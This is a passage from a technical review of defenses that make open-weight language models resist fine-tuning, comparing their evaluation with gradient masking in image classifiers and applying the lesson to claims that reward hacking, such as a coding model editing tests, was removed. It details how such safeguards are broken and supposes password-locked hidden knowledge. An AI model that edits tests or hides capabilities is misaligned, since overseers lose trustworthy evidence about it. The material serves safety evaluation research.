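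Rosati and colleagues distinguish two settings in which someone might want a model to resist training. In the "safety regime," no one is trying to defeat the defense, which is meant to prevent accidents, such as a company weakening a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for customer service. In the "security regime," attackers with varying skill and resources want the restricted behavior and will adapt to the defenses they find. Even this threat model excludes attackers who can afford to train a new model from scratch or on the defended model's outputs.

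They recommend controlling the speed of training only for the safety regime. Reward hacking is one of their examples, since a model that resists training might also resist being rewarded into bad behavior. They did not test this. The present method would also be poorly suited to it, because it blocks training on all data, including data the developer wants the model to learn from. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025), Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues had presented blocking all further training as the purpose of the early version. They described it as a lock and compared it to digital rights management.

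If a coding model already edits tests, Spectral Deformation would leave it editing them exactly as often as before and make the habit harder to train out. If developers had suppressed the habit before applying the defense, a relearning test would fail to bring it back, whether or not any of it remained. Fine-tuning the same model on a harmless task would expose the problem, because that would fail too. This check would not have caught RepNoise, because models treated with it could still learn harmless tasks.

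### Other ways to lock weights

Several other methods from 2026 obstruct training without targeting any particular knowledge for removal. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) replaces parts of a model with much deeper networks that imitate them. These networks take little extra computation to run, but training them takes much more memory or computation because the results of every layer have to be stored or recomputed. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, training the modified version to the same loss on ordinary text took at least 6.4 times as much computation as training the original. The imitation is imperfect, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.3% to 36.8%.

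Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, train only a secret 70% of a model's weights from the start. Someone who later fine-tunes all the weights disturbs the untrained 30%. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, this lowered accuracy after fine-tuning from 79% to 64% on one question-answering task. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) comes closest to deliberate gradient masking. It adds a layer that lets every input through but blocks the gradients for prohibited ones.

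Sakamoto and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could find weights like those Spectral Deformation constructs. They trained a small digit classifier to keep its outputs the same while making its loss as sharply curved as possible, and tried 29 strengths of this incentive at three learning rates. Rescaling two layers achieves both goals, but none of the training runs came close to it. The network was tiny, so the result may not hold for language models, but it fits the ordinary singular values that Rosati and colleagues found in the earlier defended models. It also suggests that a developer who trains a behavior away is unlikely to produce this extreme form of obstruction by accident. Flat regions like those that appeared to protect RepNoise, which came from training, are a more likely result.

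## Models that never learned the material: data filtering and distillation into a new network

RepNoise, TAR and most other defenses start from a model that has already learned the restricted material, so their resistance could reflect either missing knowledge or an obstacle to fine-tuning. Developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by leaving the material out of the training data, or by training a new network only on the outputs of a model that no longer shows the knowledge. If the resulting model is slow to learn the material, the simplest explanation is that it has to learn it from scratch. These models can also serve as controls that never learned the material, which the tests of RepNoise and TAR lacked.

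### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others.

The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from scientific papers related to the WMDP biology questions, producing a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of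 unrelated abilities.

In one test, the blocklist caught about 98% of the relevant papers, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strongly filtered model therefore missed some ordinary biology and may still have seen a little hazardous biology, which makes it a good but imperfect approximation of a never-trained control.

It was hard to measure what the filtered models knew, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose the right answer to the same 405 questions. The table shows accuracy with and without those questions.

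| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

In another version of the test, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

The filtered models could also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that contained none of the blocked biology. Both gained about 2 percentage points on the harder questions, so the gap between them remained.

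### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The main attack fine-tuned each model for two passes through the WMDP papers, which came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that pushes a model's internal activity on hazardous text away from its original pattern. They left out TAR because it requires a lot of compute and had already failed in other tests.

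The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over defenses applied after training. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training data to be a greater obstacle than compute, because the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce.

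Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gives better evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. It left their biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, much as unrelated data had revived abilities in the RepNoise and TAR models.

The attacks all used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, however, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that other attacks might extract more.

### What filtering leaves in place

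A model that lacks certain facts may still be able to use them when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so they suggest combining it with filtering. But no defense or combination they tried withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

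Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained, one of them on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. The researchers suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn precise scientific facts, but can pick up a tendency such as compliance from many kinds of text.

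*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* finds that, across studies, filtering out whole areas of science or engineering has produced durable safeguards, while filtering out toxic content or narrow scientific topics has not. The review also cites a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which suggests that the details of the filter matter.

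### How much of the delay comes from filtering

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their comparison of defenses at five learning rates. At the highest rate, that model needed about 126 steps to pass 60% accuracy, compared with 10 for the undefended Llama model. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

The two attacks used different data, which may explain why one succeeded in 126 steps while the other failed after 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers, while Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on questions from the test itself and held others back for scoring. Training on such questions can teach a model to spot likely answers as well as teach it biology. The 60% target was also higher than the 52.8% the unfiltered model scored without fine-tuning, so reaching it required more than making up for the text that was filtered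 out.

The difference between 126 and 10 steps also cannot be attributed to filtering alone. The Llama model has a different design, was trained on far more text and started at 48.2% accuracy, compared with 40.8% for the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues also note that the unfiltered counterpart of the filtered model hardly learned at learning rates below 10⁻⁵, whereas Llama learned even at 10⁻⁶. Some of the filtered model's slowness is therefore due to its model family.

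The unfiltered counterpart is a much better comparison, and Rosati and colleagues tested both it and the filtered model when they rescaled attention weights. Before the rescaling, the filtered model needed only slightly more updates than the unfiltered one (150 compared with 125). They used plain gradient descent rather than AdamW, so these counts are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the gap is far smaller than the one with Llama.

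Rescaling can speed up the filtered model as well as slow down the unfiltered one. The table shows accuracy after 293 updates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude from these results that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once the scale of the weights is taken into account. This is the most serious criticism of *Deep Ignorance* so far, and it undermines the use of step counts to measure what filtering achieved. But the table does not fully support the conclusion. On held-out questions, which a model cannot answer by memorizing the training set, the sped-up filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, although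 that gap is uncertain with only three runs. The comparison also uses a favorable scale for the filtered model but leaves the unfiltered model at its original scale. An attacker would choose the best scale for each, and the gap could widen again if the unfiltered model also learns faster after rescaling.

The rescaling does not affect the evidence from Wikipedia text or from the tests before fine-tuning. The filtered models probably lack much of the knowledge, even if this delays an attacker less than the original tests suggested.

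### Distilling an unlearned model into a new network

Filtering requires developers to identify the unwanted material before they train the model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied a way to do so after training. Like Papernot's group, they trained one network on another's output probabilities, but they aimed to keep an unwanted ability out of the new network.

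They began with an idealized case. They trained a small language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a control of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the control's output probabilities on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the control's outputs almost perfectly.

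When the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the control, while the student that started from random weights learned at close to the control's pace. The same thing happened when the forgotten ability was multiplication and division, with addition and subtraction kept. The students had nearly the same outputs but different starting weights, so the head start must have come from something in the old weights that did not show in the outputs. Therefore, even if a model perfectly imitates one that was never trained on the material, this does not prove that the ability was removed.

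Developers would not normally have the control model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the ability, then distilled the suppressed model into a new network. They fine-tuned the resulting models at several learning rates and judged each by the attack that recovered the most of the ability. Distillation slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases to nearly the pace of a model retrained without the data.

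RMU on arithmetic was the weakest case. After unlearning, the model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. A method that trains the model toward equal probabilities on the forgotten material did better, with 1.3% and 80%. Distillation copies whatever abilities show in the teacher's outputs, so it works best when unlearning has suppressed the unwanted ability thoroughly.

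Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

*θ*(student) = (1 − *α*) · *θ*(unlearned) + *α* · *β* · *N*

Here *N* is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, *α* sets how much of the old weights to replace, and *β* scales the noise. The student keeps all the old weights when *α* is 0 and starts as a new network when *α* and *β* are both 1. Distillation then repairs the damage using the unlearned model's outputs.

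As *α* rose, the students took longer to repair but also longer to relearn the forgotten ability. The strongest setting matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining needed. One would expect this gradual change if the old weights retain traces of the ability and the noise destroys those traces.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, a milder version of the method slowed relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

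### Retrained image classifiers as controls

Retraining a control model without the forgotten data is feasible in distillation experiments on small models and in experiments on image classifiers. In the main version of their unlearning tests, Siddiqui and colleagues made classifiers forget 500 pictures of unusual airplanes. Many of the unlearned models regained almost all of their ability to recognize these pictures, but the retrained control did not, so general improvement at recognizing airplanes cannot explain the recovery.

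Typical pictures showed no such trace, because the control got them right too. A relearning test for a language model has the same problem if the control already answers the questions well.

Siddiqui and colleagues also adapted TAR to image classifiers and applied it on top of three other unlearning methods, but it added no resistance. Methods that moved the weights farther from their original values were generally more resistant. One of the most resistant added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retained pictures, much as Lee and colleagues did with language models. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

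Distance from the original weights is a useful clue, but it cannot replace the control, because Spectral Deformation also changes some weights enormously without removing anything.

### Models that learn more slowly than the control

A safeguard can also make a model learn the material more slowly than a model that never saw it. *DETER* describes language models trained on text filtered to remove medical documents. For some of these models, the researchers also interrupted training every 50 steps for one step that raised the loss on medical text. The table shows how much medical text the largest models, with about 1 billion weights, needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

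| Training | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Documents filtered, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Individual medical words filtered | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression made learning about 20 times slower than filtering alone. The filtered model is an imperfect control because the remaining documents still contained some medical knowledge, which suppression might have counteracted. But filtering out individual medical words also reduces that knowledge, and it only roughly doubled the amount of text needed. A worse starting point does not explain the difference either, because the RMU model began with a higher loss on medical questions than the suppressed model and still caught up quickly.

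The suppression therefore probably made the weights harder to train on medical text than a lack of knowledge alone would. *DETER* leaves the cause open and claims only that the models need more fine-tuning to learn the material. All of them caught up with the unfiltered model, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to train the largest model.

Rosati and colleagues found a clearer case of obstruction in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. A copy that had never learned a particular task took an average of 75 steps to learn it, while copies that had learned and then unlearned it took an average of 252. When the researchers rescaled the attention weights of one unlearned copy without changing its outputs, the number of steps it needed fell from 280 to 25. They give no figure for a rescaled copy that had never learned the task, so the 25 steps cannot be fairly compared with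 the 75. But missing knowledge cannot explain why the unlearned copy originally needed 280 steps, far more than a copy that had never learned the task.

### Matching the control under many attacks

All these models can learn the material eventually, so the test of removal is whether the treated model learns it at about the same pace as a never-trained control, even when testers change the learning rate, the optimizer, the data and the scale of the weights. Testers need to search for the best attack on each model separately, because a setting that happens to suit the control can make the treated model look as if it retained less than it did. The comparison should also include training on data that does not contain the answers. If the treated model improves after this training and the control does not, the treated model has probably retained something.

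None of these studies runs the whole test. O'Brien and colleagues compared closely matched models but used only one learning rate in their main attack. Lee and colleagues varied the learning rate and used a proper control, but mostly on small models. *DETER* tuned the attack for each model, but its control had seen some of the material.

Multi-step adversarial training earned its reputation in 2018 by responding as expected to stronger and stronger attacks. Filtered models also respond largely as expected, since fine-tuning on biology text teaches them biology and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text does not. Testers could attack the image classifiers until accuracy stopped falling. A model that keeps learning from new text has no such stopping point, so testers need a control that was never trained on the material to judge how fast the model should learn.

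## How far the precedent carries from inputs to weights

With both image classifiers and language models, people took the failure of a gradient-based search as a fact about the model rather than a limit of the search. Carlini and colleagues note that masking can stop a gradient-based attack, but "that does not mean that the space of adversarial perturbations decreased". Similarly, slow relearning does not mean that less of a behavior is left. Qi and colleagues also draw this parallel, recalling a decade of broken image defenses and hoping that research on open-weight safeguards "will not suffer the same fate".

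The table compares the main cases. The first five concern pictures and the last four concern weights.

| Case | Claim | Obstacle to the attack | What exposed it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Attacks almost never succeed | Rounding erased the gradients | Rescaling the logits | Little or no robustness |
| Single-step adversarial training | Nearly full accuracy under attack | Misleading gradients near each picture | Random starts, more steps, transferred pictures | Some robustness to weak attacks |
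| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | About 80% accuracy under attack | An encoding with no usable slope | A smooth stand-in for the encoding | 30% accuracy |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% accuracy under attack | Too few steps, and too short ones | Longer steps, more of them, and a second attack | 0% accuracy |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 46% accuracy under attack | None found | Nothing to expose | 44% to 47% accuracy |
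| RepNoise | Removal of harmful information | Probably a nearly flat loss | Other seeds, training programs and learning rates | A delay at low learning rates |
| TAR | Resistance to thousands of steps, later hundreds | Very large gradients in the first steps | Repeated runs, smaller first steps, LoRA | At least three times as many steps as the undefended model |
| Spectral Deformation | Slower training, with nothing removed | Extreme curvature | Extra layers that spread out the enlarged values | Resistance to ordinary training |
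| Data filtering | Knowledge missing from the start | The scale of the weights, for part of the delay | Rescaling | A real gap in knowledge |

The claims about images all concern accuracy under attack, so a better attack tests them directly. The claims about weights vary more. RepNoise claims removal, while Spectral Deformation is designed to remove nothing. The precedent therefore applies most directly to claims that a model resists fine-tuning. It applies to claims of removal only when someone treats that resistance as evidence of removal.

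### The five warning signs, translated to fine-tuning

Athalye and colleagues wrote their five warning signs for attacks on image classifiers. The fine-tuning versions below are extrapolated from that list and have not been tested. Most of the original signs work because one attacker has every option that another has, and so should never do worse. Some pairs of fine-tuning methods are related in the same way.

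1. A weaker fine-tuning method beats a stronger one. Training all the weights can reach any model that LoRA can reach, so at its best it should do at least as well. Two of the attacks in the TAR paper used the same data, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The one that used LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but the one that trained all the weights recovered only part of the lost accuracy.
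2. Methods without gradients succeed where fine-tuning fails. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that such methods can draw harmful answers from models that TAR and SEAM had protected against fine-tuning.
3. Training on the answers themselves never succeeds, however long it lasts. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always win, and a large model should eventually memorize answers that it sees again and again. After 10,000 harmful examples, a network that started from random weights imitated the harmful answers, but the RepNoise model did not.
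4. Training on unrelated data brings the behavior back when training aimed at the behavior does not. This is the closest counterpart to random sampling, which ignores the gradient that an attacker would normally follow. RepNoise withstood 10,000 harmful examples in its developers' tests, but 100 harmless examples restored much of the behavior.
5. A larger budget brings no gain. At the lowest learning rate, TAR gained less than 2 percentage points in 510 steps, while the undefended model reached the target in 93.

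The fifth sign needs care because a longer run includes a shorter one only if the tester saves copies along the way and keeps the best. Even then, a saved copy can differ from the result of a shorter run, because many runs start with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually. *A Few Steps Further* cautions that its early copies come from this warm-up phase, so they do not show how little training an attacker with a shorter schedule would need. Raising the learning rate does not enlarge the budget, because it takes the model through different weights.

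A lack of progress in training can also wrongly suggest masking. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers, probably in large part because they lacked the knowledge. A tester who sees no progress should therefore check whether the same training helps an untreated model, and whether the treated model can learn something else from similar data.

A model that shows no signs of masking may still have the behavior. Image networks with injected noise passed all five original checks but were less robust than they appeared. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* calls the existing ways of confirming gradient masking crude and treats masking as a matter of degree. Treating resistance to fine-tuning as a matter of degree also makes sense, since the delay RepNoise caused depended heavily on the learning rate.

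### A fixed limit for pictures, a cost for weights

If there is a stated limit on how much a picture can be changed, whether any change within that limit fools the classifier does not depend on how anyone searches for it. But fine-tuning has no comparable limit, and enough of it will teach a capable model almost any behavior.

Rosati and colleagues considered instead trapping the training at a point where the loss on the restricted task is high but every small step raises it further. They point to theoretical work suggesting that such traps are rare in deep networks and may not always exist. Finding one would take an impractical amount of computing, and an attacker can escape by adding noise to training. A defender can therefore make a behavior harder to train into a model but has no known way to rule it out.

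Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Claims of fine-tuning resistance can have either problem. The claim that nobody can fine-tune a behavior back into a model is trivially easy to refute, since the attacker can teach the behavior again. Adding "with little effort" makes the claim untestable until someone defines how much effort that allows.

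Moving from inputs to weights also changes what a successful attack proves. If an altered picture within the allowed limit fools a classifier, that refutes the claim that the classifier is robust on that picture. A successful fine-tuning run can refute a claim of tamper resistance, but it doesn't refute a claim of removal, because the model may have learned the behavior from the new data. To test for removal, testers need to compare how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the behavior with how much it takes to teach it to a model that never had it.

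Let *C*(*M*) be the lowest cost at which any kind of fine-tuning produces the behavior in model *M*. If the treatment removed the behavior, then

*C*(treated) / *C*(never-trained control) ≈ 1

A ratio well below 1 suggests that something remains, while a ratio well above 1 suggests an obstacle. Testers never observe *C* itself, only the resources used by the best attack they found, which may be much greater.

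A weak attack on an image classifier can only make the model look more robust than it is, but a comparison of how quickly two models relearn a behavior can err in either direction. Suppose the treated model takes 200 steps and the control takes 100, for a ratio of 2. If a better learning rate cuts the treated model's count to 20, the ratio falls to 0.2, which looks like clear evidence that something remained. But if the same rate cuts the control's count to 10, the ratio is 2 again. The rescaling experiment applied its speedup only to the filtered model, so it left open whether the control would have sped up as much.

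The effects of leftover knowledge and an obstacle can also cancel out. If the leftover knowledge reduces the learning needed by nine tenths, but each training step achieves only a tenth as much, the treated model takes as long as the control. A ratio near 1 between their training times is good evidence of removal only if it stays near 1 under very different attacks.

Recovery from data that does not contain the answers avoids much of this difficulty, because it does not depend on comparing speeds.

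### Runs that fail because the model breaks

An adversarial image leaves the classifier unchanged, but fine-tuning changes the model being tested. It can damage the model so badly that it scores no better on questions about hazardous biology than a model that never learned any.

*A Few Steps Further* counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so an attack that ruins the model counts as a successful defense. In a relearning test, however, a ruined model's score gives no information about what the weights contained before the run.

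Qwen3 defended with VAA lost capability at every learning rate as its harmfulness rose. In the main relearning tests, the Spectral Deformation defense with a multiplier of 10,000 made every run break down after an average of 10 to 13 steps, although the method removes no knowledge.

A tester can guard against this by measuring an unrelated ability in every saved copy and discarding copies that fall below a floor set in advance. If the defense is designed to make the model self-destruct, every copy may fall below the floor. The tester should then report that the test had no result instead of counting it as a failure to relearn.

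Such cases can be hard to interpret. For VAA on Zephyr, the measurements do not show whether the low harmfulness comes from a real safeguard, from an obstacle that more training would overcome, or from general damage to the model.

### Why brittleness does not prove masking

A defense is brittle if small changes to the attack defeat it. Masked gradients can cause brittleness, but so can other problems. For example, when Tramèr and colleagues examined the training loss of the ensemble diversity defense for image classifiers, they found no term that seemed to encourage gradient masking; the original attacks had been too weak.

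The evidence for masking in language models is also uneven. *A Few Steps Further* illustrates anchoring-type defenses with a drawing of a model on a nearly flat stretch of the loss, where an attack makes little progress until it reaches a steeper region. The paper describes this as "one possible mechanism" and notes that TAR's training objective does not necessarily flatten the loss on harmful text. The experiments measured harmfulness and capability, not the shape of the loss, so they show that resistance faded but not what had caused the resistance.

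The evidence would be stronger if fine-tuning could not make useful progress by following gradients from the released weights, but could after a change that left the model's behavior intact. RepNoise comes closest, because a model trained with it relearned quickly after Rosati and colleagues steepened the loss without changing the model's outputs. TAR fits less well, since smaller first steps in fine-tuning were often enough to break it.

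Rosati and colleagues also considered a defense that would deliberately make the gradients too noisy to use. They dismissed it because Athalye and colleagues had shown that such defenses are easy to defeat in image classifiers. They also doubted that simply flattening the loss would work, because a flatter loss lets the attacker take longer steps. They based these predictions on theory and the image cases, and they left open whether a subtler kind of flattening could work.

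The cause of a training failure matters less for judging whether a behavior was removed than for judging whether the analogy holds. A model whose training fails because the steps explode may retain as much of the behavior as one whose gradients are zero. Finding the cause is still useful because the tester can use it to choose the next attack.

### Whether weights are easier to test than prompts

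There is a reasonable case that fine-tuning tests will work better than tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Finding a good jailbreak can take a lot of patience, while someone with full access to the weights can often gain much more from a small change, such as a new learning rate or a switch to LoRA. Defenders may also find fine-tuning attacks harder to patch one at a time. If so, a competent tester should usually be able to overcome whatever obstructs the training.

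Most of the evidence so far supports this. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate overcame all ten earlier defenses, including data filtering, and repeating the original attacks was enough to break TAR. But TAR's developers patched one kind of attack by adding it to the training, and Spectral Deformation withstood every optimizer its developers tried. Only an attack designed for that defense undid it.

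The argument also implies that a relearning test is trustworthy only as long as fine-tuning defenses are weak. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions about a dangerous subject only when the prompt contains a secret password, and also find a way to make it resist all fine-tuning. The knowledge is still in the weights, since the password brings it out, but a tester without the password would find nothing, however long the fine-tuning ran. If the developers then used the same method without a password, the same test result would be no reason to believe that the knowledge was gone.

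### The dispute over raising costs

Athalye and colleagues hold that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make an image classifier more robust. Qi and colleagues are more open to limited protection, and call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by changing the weights or if doing so is "significantly harder". Their model for such claims is a safe certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

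The two positions differ less than they seem to. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker who could easily do more, whereas the safe's rating has an explicit limit and is based on an expert attacker. Qi and colleagues also note in a footnote that a defense might make attacks harder on average, which could be "valuable in some way", without improving worst-case security.

The comparison with safes has a weakness, though. Delaying a burglar by fifteen minutes helps because a guard or the police may arrive. Nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights, and the attacker can leave the training to run overnight. A useful rating for a model would have to be based on the money, data or expertise an attack requires, and those amounts would have to be large enough to change what real attackers do.

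People disagree about how large an attack budget a defense should withstand. In the online exchange *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?*, a commenter points out that RepNoise's tests used one pass through 10,000 examples, which is tiny compared with the original training. The commenter suggests a budget of at least $1 million for an open-source community that wants to unlock a model. For a state or a large terrorist group, the commenter suggests 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, and sees no promising way to defend against that.

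One of RepNoise's developers replied that the tests had indeed used "baby" sized attacks and that these defenses would not affect groups able to train their own model, but still saw value in stopping everyone with a smaller budget. If governments could one day detect large training runs, a defense that forced attackers to spend nearly as much as a full run would be worth having. That goal is coherent, but current defenses are far from it. TAR's delay, one of the more consistent ones, was tens of extra steps for most of the learning rates tested.

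Unlearning may also have different goals for facts and tendencies. In the discussion of *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant suggests that making a model unable to relearn a bad tendency may be too ambitious, and would aim for robustness to attacks that take fewer resources. They would still feel safer if training removed the tendency from the weights, because later changes to the model could disrupt whatever suppresses it.

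Carlini and colleagues say that the reason for studying a defense should determine how researchers test it, which helps with the dispute about attack effort. A safeguard is useful if it makes attacks take more effort, as long as real attackers would notice the difference. Researchers who claim removal still have to explain the extra effort, so the warning about slower attacks applies in full until someone compares the model with a suitable control.

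### Whether researchers chose defenses that looked breakable

If researchers re-evaluate only the defenses that look weak, their results will exaggerate how often defenses fail. Athalye and colleagues largely avoided this by taking every paper that fit a simple rule from one conference. None of the studies of fine-tuning defenses did the same.

Qi and colleagues say they chose RepNoise and TAR because both papers clearly defined their threat models and stated the conditions under which the defenses would fail. This choice favors careful developers, whose defenses might be stronger than average. It also made the testers' work easier, because RepNoise's developers had already reported its weakness to high learning rates and TAR's had reported its weakness to LoRA.

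*A Few Steps Further* chose six of fifteen defenses to cover both strategies and three of the four kinds of loss. Its procedure was fairly generous to them, since for four of the six the researchers looked for settings that kept harmfulness low and capability high before they attacked. But they had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which its developers had designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, to block harmful answers instead. Some of the fifteen defenses were meant for fine-tuning services, where the provider still controls later training.

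Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the defense's own threat model. So when a method meant for a fine-tuning service fails on downloaded weights, the failure shows that the method is a poor safeguard for open models, but not that the original claim about it was false.

Rosati and colleagues compared their own new method with ten older ones, so they had an interest in seeing the older ones fail. But they used ordinary fine-tuning as the attack and also ran it on an undefended model. Rosati had also led the development of RepNoise, one of the methods that failed.

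Publication may add a further bias, since a paper that breaks a defense is probably easier to publish than one that tries and fails. This selection is not a strong reason to dismiss the individual failures, but it means they cannot be treated as a failure rate. In the image studies, seven of nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. A comparable figure for fine-tuning would require a sample chosen by a fixed rule, such as every defense at one conference whose developers released the weights.

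## What the precedent implies for claims that reward hacking was removed

Suppose a developer trains a coding model to stop editing tests, then fine-tunes it on examples of test editing. The habit comes back slowly, and the developer concludes that it had been removed. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a model that still had the habit would usually relearn it quickly. That may be true after ordinary corrective training, but training for fine-tuning resistance is meant to make relearning slow even when the habit remains.

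### How much slow relearning should count

Suppose that before the test, removal and retention of the habit are equally likely. Suppose also that a model relearns slowly 90% of the time if the habit is gone and 10% of the time if it remains. After a slow result, the probability of removal is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

If the developer used a method that makes retained habits return slowly too, the chance that a retained habit passes the test might rise from 10% to 80%. The same test result would then give a probability of removal of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, so the developer would have learned almost nothing. Even if removed habits always returned slowly, the probability would be only 56%, because retained habits would still pass 80% of the time.

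An adaptive test, with the learning rate, optimizer and data chosen to suit this model, can recover much of the lost information. Suppose a model that passed the first test also passes the adaptive one 90% of the time if the habit is gone and 20% of the time if it remains. The odds of removal after the first test were 0.9 to 0.8, or 1.125. Passing the adaptive test multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, to about 5.1, which is a probability of 83.5%. Repeating the first test with a new random seed would help much less, because a retained habit that returned slowly once will probably do so again at the same settings. If models with and without the habit both pass the repeat 95% of the time, the probability of removal stays at 53%.

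The starting probability also matters. Someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that reward hacking was removed should raise that to 22% after the first test and 56% after both.

Nobody has measured these rates for reward hacking. Rosati and colleagues compared nine earlier defenses and found that most of the defended models resisted fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, but none did at the highest. This gives a rough idea of how much the choice of test can change the rates. If those models had kept most of their knowledge, a test at the lowest learning rate would have wrongly passed most of them.

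### How reinforcement learning can hide a hack

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, so a hack that the model almost never tries will return slowly even if nothing else prevents it. A tester might still prefer to put the model back into the kind of reinforcement learning that produced the hack, with tests it can edit and a reward for passing them, because this looks more realistic than fine-tuning on written examples.

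Take a model that uses a softmax to choose between two options, editing the tests with probability *p* or solving the task honestly with probability 1 − *p*. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an option's score, or logit, is the option's probability times its advantage, according to a formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019). The advantage is how much more the option earns than the model's average. For the hack, this is (1 − *p*) times the difference in reward, so the slope is

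*p*(1 − *p*) · (*r*(hack) − *r*(honest))

If the model's probability *p* of producing the hack is one in a million and the hack earns one point more than the honest solution, reinforcement learning raises expected reward, whose slope with respect to the hack's score is about 0.000001. Supervised fine-tuning on one written example of the hack raises the logarithm of *p*, whose slope is 1 − *p*, or 0.999999. With a learning rate of 1 and only the hack's score changing, supervised training makes the hack as likely as the honest solution in about 15 steps, while reinforcement learning needs about a million. Both start from the same model, so the difference in steps is not evidence about what the weights contain.

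Even this formula overstates how effective reinforcement learning is, because it averages over everything the model might do, while a real run uses only a sample of attempts. If the model makes 100,000 attempts and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a hack, there is about a 90% chance that none is a hack, and then the run gives hacking no reward.

Rounding erased the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), in defensive distillation, and dividing the logits by the temperature restored it. A tester could try something similar by sampling from the language model at a temperature of 3, which raises a one-in-a-million option to about one in a hundred. But the model makes thousands of choices in a row and would probably write nonsense at that temperature, so written examples of the hack are a more practical remedy.

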